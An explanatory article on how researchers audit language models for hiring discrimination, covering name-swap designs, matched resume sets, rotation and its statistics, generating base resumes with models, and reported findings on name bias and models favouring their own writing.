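# Equally Qualified Resumes in Tests of Language Models for Hiring Discrimination

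## How language models are tested for hiring discrimination

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes replies to the text it receives. Some employers now give a language model a job description and a set of resumes and ask it which applicants to interview. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, so it matters whether the model's answers change with those traits.

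Researchers test language models for hiring discrimination by writing resumes for fictional applicants, varying some sign of group membership, and comparing the model's responses. This method is called a correspondence audit, and social scientists were using it on human employers decades before anyone tried it on software. It is meant to show whether a candidate with the same qualifications would have fared differently if the resume had suggested membership in another group.

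A demographic cue is anything on a resume that suggests race, gender or another protected trait, such as a name, a pronoun or a club membership. A confound is any other difference between candidates that could explain a difference in outcome. Suppose Greg's resume lists six years of experience and Jamal's lists four, and the model picks Greg. The reason could be the name or the two extra years, and no statistical analysis of that one pair can separate them. Auditors therefore spend much of their effort making the resumes equally strong.

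### How a model screens resumes

SHRM, a professional association for human-resources staff, surveyed people in the field in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% reported AI use in recruiting. That figure includes interview scheduling and job advertising as well as resume screening, so the share of employers that use a language model to judge applicants is probably smaller. But the tools are easy to get. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that Greenhouse and Lever, two commercial hiring systems, use AI to analyze resumes in the early filtering of candidates.

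The simplest method is to show the model one resume at a time and ask for a score or a verdict, so that candidates are not compared with each other. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should go on to a phone screen.

A model can also compare two candidates. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), the model receives a job description with Resume A and Resume B, and chooses the stronger match or, if the two are equally suitable, a tie. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) similarly lets the model abstain when the candidates are equally qualified. Other audits use a forced choice, in which the model must pick one candidate. When the resumes really are equal, a tie is the correct answer, but allowing ties can hide a slight preference. A forced choice reveals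 that preference, but it also produces a winner when the model has almost no preference.

When a model compares resumes instead of scoring them one at a time, it may also favour a candidate because of their place in the list, a tendency known as position bias. One version of the prompt in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* asks the model not to prefer a candidate merely for being listed first.

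With more applicants, the model can put a whole list in order, and the employer works down from the top. Retrieval reaches a ranking by another route, and here the model writes nothing at all. It converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Software then compares the list for the job description, *a*, with the list for each resume, *b*, by cosine similarity:

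cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran a screening of this kind with three embedding models, took the top 10% of resumes for each job and counted how many belonged to each racial group. Nobody asks the model in such a system whether a candidate is qualified. The candidate's name is part of the resume's text, so it can change the numbers as any other words can.

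Whichever arrangement an audit copies, the auditor usually compares selection rates across groups. A group's selection rate is the share of comparisons or applications in which its candidates succeed.

### Audits of human employers

Economists began using fictitious resumes because earlier methods could not reliably isolate discrimination. A survey can show that Black workers earn less than white workers with the same schooling, but the gap might come from differences that employers see and surveys do not record. To address this, researchers matched pairs of actors, one from each group, on height, age, dress and dialect, trained them for days, and sent them to real job interviews. Critics replied that the two actors still differed in many ways, that they knew the purpose of the study and might adjust their behavior to fit it, and that the expense kept the number of pairs so low that one badly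 matched pair could determine the result.

Fictitious written applications avoid most of this. British researchers had been sending them since around 1970, although some of the early studies reintroduced a confound by giving minority and majority candidates different educational backgrounds. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) made the method famous with *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 resumes. They usually sent each employer four resumes, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose which resume at each quality level got a distinctively African-American name and which got a distinctively White one.

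Employers called back 9.65% of resumes with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, or about one in 10 and one in 15. The four resumes sent to each employer differed, but they didn't need to be identical because the names were assigned at random. Over thousands of applications, stronger resumes could be concentrated in one group only by chance.

The evidence of discrimination in a resume test comes from the combined results, because a single employer who calls one applicant and ignores another proves very little. For "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?", researchers sent employers fictitious resumes under White and African-American names. No candidate heard back for 83% of the advertisements. Employers favoured the White names in 8.4% of cases and the African-American names in 3.5%.

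Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, addressed that weakness by applying to the same companies repeatedly. They chose 108 large firms, sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, and aimed to send each job four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. They sent more than 83,000 applications in total. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of employer contact within 30 days by 2.1 percentage points, about 9% of the contact rate for Black applicants.

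Discrimination varied widely among firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, but some firms preferred men and others preferred women. Audits of different employers, or of different models, can therefore produce quite different results.

### When the decision-maker is a model

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen language models using almost the same design as Kline and colleagues. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they built four pairs of candidates, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, saying yes to only the White name in 953 and only the Black name in 443. This is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, close to what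 Kline and colleagues had measured among employers. The thirteen later models showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points.

The most obvious change is that tests of language models are much larger. A firm in the study by Kline and colleagues could receive at most 1,000 applications, spread over several waves, while each of the fourteen models judged 48,048 candidate profiles in the tests of race alone. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, planned 1,490,400 requests, with 2,484 resumes in twelve identity versions each sent to five models in two recruiter roles, five times per role. An audit of that size can detect gaps far too small to show up in a few hundred callbacks.

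Researchers also have less need for secrecy when they test language models than when they test employers. An employer who received the same resume under two names would notice, so field researchers disguise their applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan varied fonts, layouts and cover letters, while Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs and never used a name twice at one firm. A model that gets each resume in a separate request, with no stored history, has no record of the previous one, so the researcher can submit the same resume under as many names as needed.

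Researchers also repeat tests because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, had GPT-4 rank each pair of resumes ten times. Gao and colleagues instead set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, to zero.

The reasons for a model's decisions are harder to determine. Field audits seldom reveal an employer's reasons either, since the employer does not know about the test and often sees only one version of the candidate. But a researcher could in principle interview a recruiter afterwards about past decisions or instructions from superiors. With a model, the nearest equivalent is to request an explanation along with the decision. Glazko and colleagues did this for every ranking and found both open and indirect prejudice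 against disabled people in the explanations.

A model's explanation of its ranking is more output from the same program, and the procedure doesn't check whether it describes what produced the ranking. The rationales that Keita and colleagues collected used more adjectives of warmth for women than for men. Most of that difference came from words the researchers had written into the resumes, and it shrank sharply when they excluded those words from the count. Such explanations are good evidence of how a model writes about candidates, but much weaker evidence of why it preferred one over another.

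### What "equally qualified" can mean

Audits use the phrase in three senses, and a good deal turns on which one a study has in mind.

The strictest way to make resumes equally qualified is to use the same text for each candidate. In a name-swap design, the researcher takes a base resume, meaning one with no demographic cues yet, and submits it under different names, so the candidates have the same qualifications. The audit by Gao and colleagues uses this design.

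Resumes with equal qualifications can still differ in ways that affect the result. In the resumes that Keita and colleagues used, the work history, education and skills matched word for word, but the male versions also contained adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic". The models estimated higher salaries for the men. The team then measured the effects separately. In the cases where the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive wording explained the rest. A reader who took "identical qualifications" to mean identical resumes would have wrongly attributed the whole gap to gender cues in the header.

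In a looser sense, resumes are equally qualified if they show the same job-relevant qualifications, though they may differ in wording, employers and layout. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) builds its resumes from lists of such qualifications. Its baseline candidate for a backend software job has three years of development in the programming language Go, plus the three skills that the posting requires. The study makes weaker variants by removing required qualifications and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. This standard is easy to check but coarse, because two candidates can have every listed qualification while one of them has a better-known employer or a more convincing account of the work.

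In the remaining sense, two resumes are equally qualified if people who read them without any demographic cue rate them about the same. These ratings can reflect things that a checklist misses, such as a career that seems to have stalled, but they also depend on the raters. People may rate two resumes alike for different reasons, and a model may still rate one higher because of differences unrelated to race or gender.

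A matched set is a group of differently worded base resumes for one job, chosen because they describe equally qualified candidates. Since no set matches perfectly, researchers can add rotation, which gives every group's cues to every base resume equally often so that no group always gets the better one. Rotation balances the assignment on a fixed schedule, while Bertrand and Mullainathan relied on random assignment.

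Some audits deliberately compare resumes that are not equally qualified. Glazko and colleagues compared a resume with a copy that added an award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a membership, all connected with disability. The copy was stronger by design, so weaker qualifications could not explain why a model ranked it lower. This method works well for showing that a penalty exists but less well for measuring its size, because nobody knows how much the extra items should have helped.

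Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates to interview from matched sets of resumes for 16 occupations. The participants chose with or without simulated AI recommendations, which in some conditions favoured one racial group. Although the experiment tested people, its resumes had to meet the same requirements as those in an audit of a model, and the steps that follow use the team's method of making them as a running example.

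## Choosing between one resume under many names and several equal resumes

Before writing any resumes, an auditor has to decide how to make the candidates equal. The simplest method is a name-swap, which uses the same resume text for every group and changes only the name. An auditor who can run a very large test could instead draw each candidate's schooling, jobs and skills at random, so that the groups are equal on average. Matched sets, which use different but equally strong resumes, take more work because someone has to write and compare several resumes for each job. The choice depends mostly on whether the model judges candidates one at a time or side by side.

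### The same text under many names

Most audits of language models swap names, according to Keita and colleagues' review of earlier work. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan did this with three embedding models. They took 554 resumes in nine occupations from a public collection and copied each one under 80 first names, half associated with Black people and half with White people. The surname was always Williams, because an American called Williams is about as likely to be Black as White. The models compared every copy with real job descriptions, and the researchers counted how often each group's names appeared in the top 10% of matches.

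Each test covered one model and one occupation. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better than women's in 51.9% of tests and worse in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test.

Copying the resume made the qualifications equal, but the names differed in frequency as well as race. To imitate the US population, the researchers had picked White names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black men's names. When they repeated the tests with names of roughly equal frequency, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. An auditor's conclusion could therefore depend on which names they chose.

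The 85.1% is also easy to misread, because it is a share of tests and doesn't measure how much better the White names did. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data to measure the difference. For one model, GritLM, they took the 50 top-ranked resumes for each job description and divided the lower selection rate by the higher one, using only the men's names. The ratio averaged 0.763. A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, and 55% of the screenings had a ratio below 0.8.

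But chance has a large effect on a shortlist of 50. If the places had been filled by coin flip, the ratio would have averaged about 0.81, and about 48% of shortlists would have fallen below 0.8. So the White men's names had a consistent advantage, but it was small on a typical shortlist.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications from 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. Each application included a resume and a transcript of a recorded interview. They first had GPT-3.5 rate the actual applicants from 1 to 5. White applicants were more likely to get at least a 4, while Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to get a 5. Neither gap could establish bias, because the groups might have differed in qualifications.

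The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities. Eight models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), describes the models as slightly favouring women and non-White candidates.

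Gaebler and colleagues also removed names and pronouns from the real applications, and the gaps between groups barely changed. Models could still infer race and gender from what remained. A screening program that deleted every name would pass a name-swap audit even if it marked applicants down for other signs of their race or gender.

A name-swap test needs a range of base resumes, because the effect of a name can depend on the resume. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a test that included a copy of each resume with no name. One model, labelled Gemini-fast, rated an underqualified candidate lower with a man's or a woman's name than with no name. Another, Claude-fast, rated a well-qualified human-resources candidate higher with either kind of name. An audit that compared only men's and women's names would have missed both effects, and auditors who used a single resume might have mistaken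 one of them for a general rule.

The main advantage of testing one resume under many names is that it removes noise from differences in qualifications. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo gave both names the same answer in about 94% of pairs. Those pairs add nothing to the measured difference between names, however strong or weak the candidate was.

### Random qualifications in large numbers

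In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomized the content of resumes instead of putting different names on the same resume. They downloaded 25,000 real resumes, 1,250 for each of 20 entry-level jobs, and extracted the work experience, education and skills. They then built about 361,000 fictitious resumes by drawing each of these parts at random from what the real applicants had listed. They gave each resume a random name that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man, and had GPT-3.5 score it from 0 to 100.

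The researchers relied on the law of large numbers instead of matching candidates with one another. With about 90,000 resumes in each group, the average qualifications should be almost the same, so a gap in average scores must come from the names. The gaps were small. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower.

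Small differences in score can still matter near a cutoff. About 35% of the candidates scored 80 or more. If an employer hired all of them, a Black woman's chance of being hired would be 1.7 percentage points higher than a similar White man's, a White woman's would be 1.4 points higher, and a Black man's would be 1.4 points lower.

The team repeated the analysis 500 times, each time on a random 20% of the data, to check that a few odd resumes had not produced the result. Black women's advantage stayed above 0.20 points in more than 99% of the repeats. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men below White men. The groups were alike only on average, although the summary calls the candidates "otherwise identical".

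These studies mostly tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their results are poor evidence about the models employers use now, though their designs are still in use.

### When the candidates have to differ

Name-swapping suits a model that receives one candidate at a time. It works badly when the model has to choose between candidates in the same prompt, or rank a list of them as Bloomberg reporters had OpenAI's models do in 2024. If two applicants have the same employers and job descriptions under different names, the prompt looks like a discrimination test rather than anything a recruiter would send. Developers train models to avoid discriminating, so the model's answers may differ from those it would give about ordinary applicants.

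A forced choice between copies has another drawback: a preference too weak to matter between two real applicants could settle every comparison.

People would notice if several candidates had the same resume. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, each participant saw five candidates on one screen and had four minutes to choose three for interview. The researchers told participants only that they wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and made decisions more efficient. They also added an unqualified fifth candidate from another racial group, partly to disguise the comparison. Giving Jamal Washington and Todd Miller the same career would have exposed the comparison, so the team generated eight work histories for each job and used the four that people had rated most alike.

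Retrieval is an exception, even though it produces a ranking. An embedding model processes each resume separately, so one copy doesn't affect another's score. For secondary school teachers, Wilson and Caliskan put each of 20 resumes under 80 names, for a pool of 1,600 documents, and the duplicates caused no problem.

Wilson and colleagues could give the software copies of the same work history under different names, even though participants in their experiment saw the work histories as belonging to different people. To find a realistic level of AI bias for the experiment, they put each of their 64 full names on each of their 64 work histories and ran the resulting resumes through the same three embedding models. White names did better than Black names in 44 of 48 tests.

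*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* uses a method between copying and matching. Researchers copied a base resume, had a language model reword the copy without changing the qualifications, and then added different demographic cues to the two versions. The rewording makes the pair look less artificial. Even though the qualifications were equal, the models being tested did not reliably declare a tie when allowed to.

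Rewording can also introduce a confound. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that AI-polished prose and layout quirks were among the changes that destabilized model judgments the most, even though the candidate's competence stayed the same.

### What rotation corrects

Suppose an auditor has two resumes, A and B, for the same job. When the resumes have no names, the model picks A in 60% of comparisons. The auditor then puts a White name on A and a Black name on B, and never swaps them. If the model ignores names, it still picks the White candidate 60% of the time and the Black candidate 40%. The auditor measures a gap of 20 percentage points, caused entirely by the difference between the resumes.

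More comparisons would not help. After 100,000 of them the auditor would have a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Rotation solves the problem. In half the comparisons A has the White name, and the White candidate wins 60%. In the other half B has it, and the White candidate wins 40%. The average is

(60% + 40%) / 2 = 50%

which is the right answer for a model that ignores names. The calculation works for any pair of resumes, however unequal. If A won 95% of the time, the White candidate would win 95% in one half and 5% in the other, and the average would again be 50%.

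Rotating resumes without matching them first causes problems when the name does have an effect.

### What matching preserves

The effect of a name is easiest to follow in log-odds. A candidate's odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of *x* correspond to a chance of winning of

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

When *x* is 0, the chance is 50%. Let a White name add 0.3 to a candidate's log-odds.

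If the two resumes are equal, a White name raises a candidate's log-odds of winning from 0 to 0.3, which raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57.4%. An auditor would detect that increase without much difficulty.

Now let resume A win 95% of the time without names, which is log-odds of 2.94. With the White name on A, the log-odds rise to 3.24 and the White candidate wins 96.2% of comparisons. With the White name on B, they rise from −2.94 to −2.64 and the White candidate wins 6.6%. The rotated average is

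(96.2% + 6.6%) / 2 = 51.4%

The name has as much influence as before, but few decisions are close enough for it to change the outcome, so the advantage it gives shrinks from 7.4 points to 1.4.

An auditor who counts wins needs about 350 independent comparisons between equal resumes to have an 80% chance of detecting the name effect at the 5% significance level. With the 95:5 pair, the auditor needs about 9,500. A statistical model that accounts for which resume had which name reduces this to about 1,800, still about five times as many as with equal resumes.

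Small mismatches distort the result much less. With a 60:40 pair, the rotated average is 57.2%, almost the same as for equal resumes, and with an 80:20 pair it is 54.8%. The resumes therefore don't have to be perfectly matched, as long as none of them wins nearly every time.

Position in the list can hide an effect in the same way. In the tests that *Fragile preferences* describes, GPT-4o-mini chose between two candidates and strongly preferred one of the two positions. The candidate in that position won 93.6% of comparisons between people of the same gender and 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman. Women won 54.8% of the mixed comparisons overall. If the log-odds arithmetic holds here, they would have won very roughly 68% without the position preference.

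A side-by-side audit needs both rotation, which removes the bias that comes from unequal resumes, and matching, which keeps the effect of the name large enough to detect.

### Whether random assignment makes matching unnecessary

Anyone who accepts the reasoning of An and colleagues could object that matching is wasted effort. Random assignment already stops any group from having better resumes on average, and requests to a model are cheap. For candidates who are scored one at a time, the objection is sound if the sample is large enough. The number of candidates needed in each group is roughly

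*n* = 7.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the overall selection rate, *d* is the gap to detect, and 7.84 again corresponds to an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level. At a selection rate of 35%, a gap of 10 points needs about 360 candidates per group. A gap of 1.4 points, like the one for Black men, needs about 18,000. An and colleagues had about 90,000, which was ample. A few hundred random resumes would have told them almost nothing about a gap of that size.

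The number of different resumes is what matters here, and repeated requests don't increase it. If an auditor randomly assigns four resumes of different strength to two White and two Black candidates, there is a one-in-three chance that the two strongest go to the same group. If that happens and the assignment stays fixed, sending those four candidates to the model thousands of times won't correct the imbalance. With so few resumes, rotating them among the candidates is much safer than a single random draw.

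In side-by-side tasks, the objection fails for a different reason. Randomisation, like rotation, makes the comparison fair on average, but it keeps pairs in which one resume is clearly stronger. If most random pairs are like this, the measured effect of the name will be closer to 51.4% than to 57.4%. An auditor with an enormous budget can still detect it, but anyone else is better off choosing resumes of similar quality.

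Matching matters most in tests on people. Wilson and colleagues had 1,526 usable decisions spread over 36 combinations of AI recommendation, job status and racial comparison, or about 42 per combination. If qualifications had been drawn at random, many participants would have picked the strongest candidates, leaving little room for race or the AI recommendation to change their choices.

Matching has drawbacks too. It takes time and, if people judge the resumes, money. It usually leaves a handful of resumes per job, so a result may depend on the particular careers in them, while An and colleagues could cover a wide range of entry-level applicants. A matched set also measures the name's effect in close decisions, where it is largest. Many real decisions are not close, and 57.4% would overstate the effect in those.

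Random qualifications are seldom the best choice for testing a model directly, because a model that receives each resume in a separate request has no access to the earlier ones and can't detect a repeat. If An and colleagues had sent every resume under a name from each of the four groups, they would have kept the same variety of applicants, removed the noise from qualifications, and needed far fewer resumes. Gaebler and colleagues did much the same with 801 real applications.

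| Task | Suitable design | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|
| A model scores or accepts candidates one at a time | Name-swap across many different base resumes | Names that differ in more than race or gender |
| An embedding model ranks a pool of resumes | Name-swap, with every name on every resume | How common each name is |
| A model compares candidates in one prompt | Matched set with rotation | Differences in wording, and position in the list |
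| People choose among several candidates | Matched set with rotation | Few decisions, and participants guessing the purpose |
| An employer or system would notice repeated text | Random qualifications, or random names on different resumes | Thousands of applications needed for small gaps |

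## Generating the resumes before any name is attached

A matched set needs several resumes for the same job that differ in wording and employers but not in quality, and real resumes rarely meet that requirement. Wilson and colleagues wanted candidates for 16 occupations, from sales engineer to textile presser, which existing resume collections didn't cover. They also chose not to copy profiles from sites such as LinkedIn, because of people's privacy and the sites' rules. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* points out that public resumes may also be in the tested model's training data.

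Both teams had a language model write the resumes instead. This is quick and cheap, but the model (the generator) makes up each candidate's career, and a name in the prompt can change what it makes up. Auditors therefore generate the base resumes first and add the demographic cues afterwards.

### What a name in the prompt does

An auditor who asks a model for finished resumes for Emily and Greg, both accountants, may get resumes that differ in more than the name. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues did something similar with ChatGPT in 2025, though to study stereotypes rather than to build an audit. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, they requested resumes in 54 occupations under 16 women's names and 16 men's names, and got almost 17,300 for each gender. The women's resumes described younger and less experienced people. Walsh, in a summary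 for the University of California, puts the age difference at 1.6 years.

The team then had ChatGPT score the resumes from 1 to 100, and the women's resumes got lower scores. Those scores alone don't show whether ChatGPT marked women down for their names, for the experience it had left out of their resumes, or for both. The missing experience is a finding in a study of stereotypes, but in a hiring audit it would be a confound introduced by the auditor.

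Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) saw the same problem in GPT-3.5. They used 32 names that varied in race and gender, and had the model score resumes in one study and write them in another. The resumes it wrote for women's names showed less experience.

*Automating Inequality?*, a paper published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in November 2026, covers 98 occupations in the US labor market. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models wrote 35,280 resumes, and the researchers assigned a gender at random in each prompt. If the resumes were divided evenly, each model wrote 60 for each occupation.

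The researchers removed direct references to gender and trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to recover the gender in the prompt. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing if both genders were equally common. Antipov (2026) writes in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian account of the study, that the clues were in the descriptions, which more often mentioned friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties in the women's resumes.

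So deleting the name afterwards doesn't undo its effect. If the auditor changes the name on Emily's resume to "Greg", Greg gets the shorter career and the reputation for being helpful that were written for Emily. Rotating the names would give such resumes to men and women equally often, so neither group would gain on average. But half the candidates would then have a name that doesn't fit the rest of the resume, and the evaluating model might react to the mismatch.

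The effect on scores in *Automating Inequality?* was small and depended on the job. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs, and had a similar advantage where they hold more than 80%. Part of the difference came from the resumes' wording and part from the stated gender, which could change a model's rating even when the rest of the document stayed the same. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School observed in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the disadvantage in some occupations and the advantage in others cancel out, leaving an average gap of almost zero. An auditor who pooled many occupations to test a generator for gender bias could easily conclude that it had none.

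### Whether a prompt without a name is neutral

Leaving out the name prevents the generator from writing one kind of resume for women and another for men, but it may still write as if the candidate had a particular gender. For example, it may write a nurse practitioner's work history much as it would for a woman, and a construction manager's as it would for a man. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), the preregistration for *Automating Inequality?*, includes a condition for this, in which the researchers don't tell the model the job seeker's gender.

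A default of this kind does much less damage than a name in the prompt. Every base resume for the job comes from the same request, so they should all lean roughly the same way, and rotation pairs each one with names from every group. A strongly leaning resume may still suit one group's names better than another's. An auditor can check for this by training a classifier like the one above on resumes with a stated gender, then running it on the nameless ones.

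*Automating Inequality?* found that asking the generator for gender neutrality left most of the bias in place, as Bot Mutiny reports. Including detailed education and experience in the prompt helped more. It reduced the differences in content, presumably because the model had less to invent. The bias in evaluation persisted, but an auditor wants to keep that bias because the audit is supposed to measure it.

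### Eight work histories for each occupation

Wilson and colleagues generated work histories with ChatGPT-4o, which ranked among the best models on a public leaderboard in December 2024. They followed the general approach of Armstrong and colleagues but requested histories for hypothetical candidates and attached identities later. They generated eight histories for each occupation, 128 in all. Each finished resume combined one work history with a name and additional interests, and only the name and interests signalled race.

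Half of the occupations paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year and half paid $30,000 to $35,000. The lower-paid group included housekeepers, ushers and bus persons (who clear restaurant tables). Employers ask for few formal qualifications in such jobs, so a checklist would hardly distinguish applicants. Recruiters have to rely mostly on work history, which makes it a sensible thing to generate and compare.

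Wilson and colleagues needed only four histories per occupation but generated eight, which allowed them to discard the ones that stood out. If the quality of the histories follows a bell curve, the strongest and weakest of eight will differ by about 2.8 standard deviations on average, and the strongest and weakest of the middle four by about 0.95. Discarding the two best and the two worst therefore cuts the spread to about a third, provided the auditor can tell which ones they are. The team relied on human ratings to identify them.

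This procedure relies almost entirely on the raters to match the resumes. Asking for eight work histories does not make them equally good, so if the ratings are poor, the set will be poorly matched however well the generator writes. The advantage is that the candidates look like different people. For example, one may have spent years in one place while another moved around.

### Building resumes from a list of qualifications

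In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman and colleagues instead define equal qualification before generating any resumes. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from public postings on Greenhouse. A language model sorted the qualifications in each description into required and preferred, then wrote a base resume that met every required qualification and none of the preferred ones.

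The definition uses sets. For a job *j*, let *X*ⱼ⁺ be the set of attributes relevant to doing the job, which here means the required and preferred qualifications together. Let *f*(*c*) be the set of all attributes of candidate *c*, including name, race, gender and hobbies. Two candidates *c* and *c*′ are equally qualified if

*f*(*c*) ∩ *X*ⱼ⁺ = *f*(*c*′) ∩ *X*ⱼ⁺

The symbol ∩ picks out what two sets have in common, so the equation says that both candidates have exactly the same relevant attributes. Candidate *c* is better if

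*f*(*c*) ∩ *X*ⱼ⁺ ⊃ *f*(*c*′) ∩ *X*ⱼ⁺

that is, if *c* has every relevant attribute that *c*′ has and at least one more.

Suppose an employer is hiring a wind turbine technician, one of the jobs in the study. The posting requires two years of electrical maintenance, a climbing certificate and the ability to read circuit diagrams, and it lists experience with hydraulics and a second language as preferred. The generator can then produce the following resumes, where *k* is the number of qualifications it adds or removes.

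| Resume | Relevant qualifications | Correct choice against the base resume |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Electrical maintenance, climbing certificate, circuit diagrams | |
| Stronger, *k* = 1 | The same three, plus hydraulics | The stronger resume |
| Weaker, *k* = 1 | Electrical maintenance, circuit diagrams | The base resume |
| Reworded | The same three in different words | A tie |

In the study, *k* runs from 1 to 3, and the program randomly picks which qualifications to add or remove. The bias test uses the reworded pair.

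The definition doesn't rank every pair. A technician might have hydraulics experience, which the base candidate lacks, but not the base candidate's climbing certificate. Neither candidate has all of the other's qualifications, so the definition can't rank them, although an employer would probably have a firm view about letting someone climb a turbine without a certificate. The authors describe their conditions as sufficient for a judgment and allow that there may be other grounds for one.

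Rewording can make one resume in a pair more appealing even when the list of qualifications stays the same. A generator told to reword "maintained electrical equipment" could write "led the maintenance of electrical equipment". Leadership isn't among the posting's qualifications, so the two candidates are still equally qualified by definition, but many recruiters would prefer the second. Language models tend to improve prose when asked to change it, so changes like this are probably common.

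The unequal pairs serve as a control. A model that called every comparison a tie would look fair on equal resumes, even if it couldn't tell candidates apart. Llama 3.3 70B often called ties when one candidate was better. When the resumes differed by one qualification, it picked the better candidate in only 44% of the pairs written by Claude and 50% of those written by Gemini. Across all the unequal pairs, 94% of its errors were unjustified ties. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% and 93% of the one-qualification pairs, and in 99% of pairs that differed by three qualifications.

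### Checking what the generator wrote

A generator can fail to follow its instructions, so someone has to read the output. Castleman and colleagues read a random sample of 54 unequal pairs and 26 reworded pairs, and removed four pairs with minor errors. In some of the faulty pairs, the generator had changed a skill in the summary but not in the rest of the resume. The team also discarded unequal pairs whose texts differed by fewer than 120 characters, because it considered such edits trivial. These corrections changed the models' accuracy on unequal pairs by an average of 0.4 percentage points and a maximum of 3.

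Four of the 80 pairs were faulty, which is 5%, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. The reworded pairs matter most for a bias audit, and the team read only 26 of them. Even if all 26 were sound, up to about 11% of the unread ones could be faulty.

Such errors are tolerable in an audit with thousands of pairs and rotated names, because they affect every group alike and add noise instead of bias. They are not tolerable in a matched set of four resumes, where one bad resume is a quarter of the material, so an auditor with a small set should read every resume in full.

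### When a model prefers its own writing

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate text it wrote above equivalent text from another source. It can lead a model to favor one of two resumes that people would consider perfectly matched. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu and colleagues) tested this tendency on resumes. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results, reporting that models preferred resumes they had generated themselves to human-written equivalents 67% to 82% of the time. The evidence that a model prefers its own resumes to another model's is weaker, because Xu and colleagues tested this only to a limited extent and some of the evaluating models showed no consistent preference.

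Pagan and colleagues compared models on a much larger scale, using cover letters. Eleven models each wrote a letter for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, 5,500 letters in all. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. Since all eleven letters for a candidate described the same person, the team could subtract a scoring model's average for that candidate from each of its scores and see which models' letters it scored higher.

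When also given the candidate's CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own letters. But other models also gave some of these letters higher scores. Averaged over all nine evaluators, DeepSeek V4 Flash's letters gained 0.10 points, and those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 0.12 each. Subtracting these average gains leaves an extra 0.12 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and only 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

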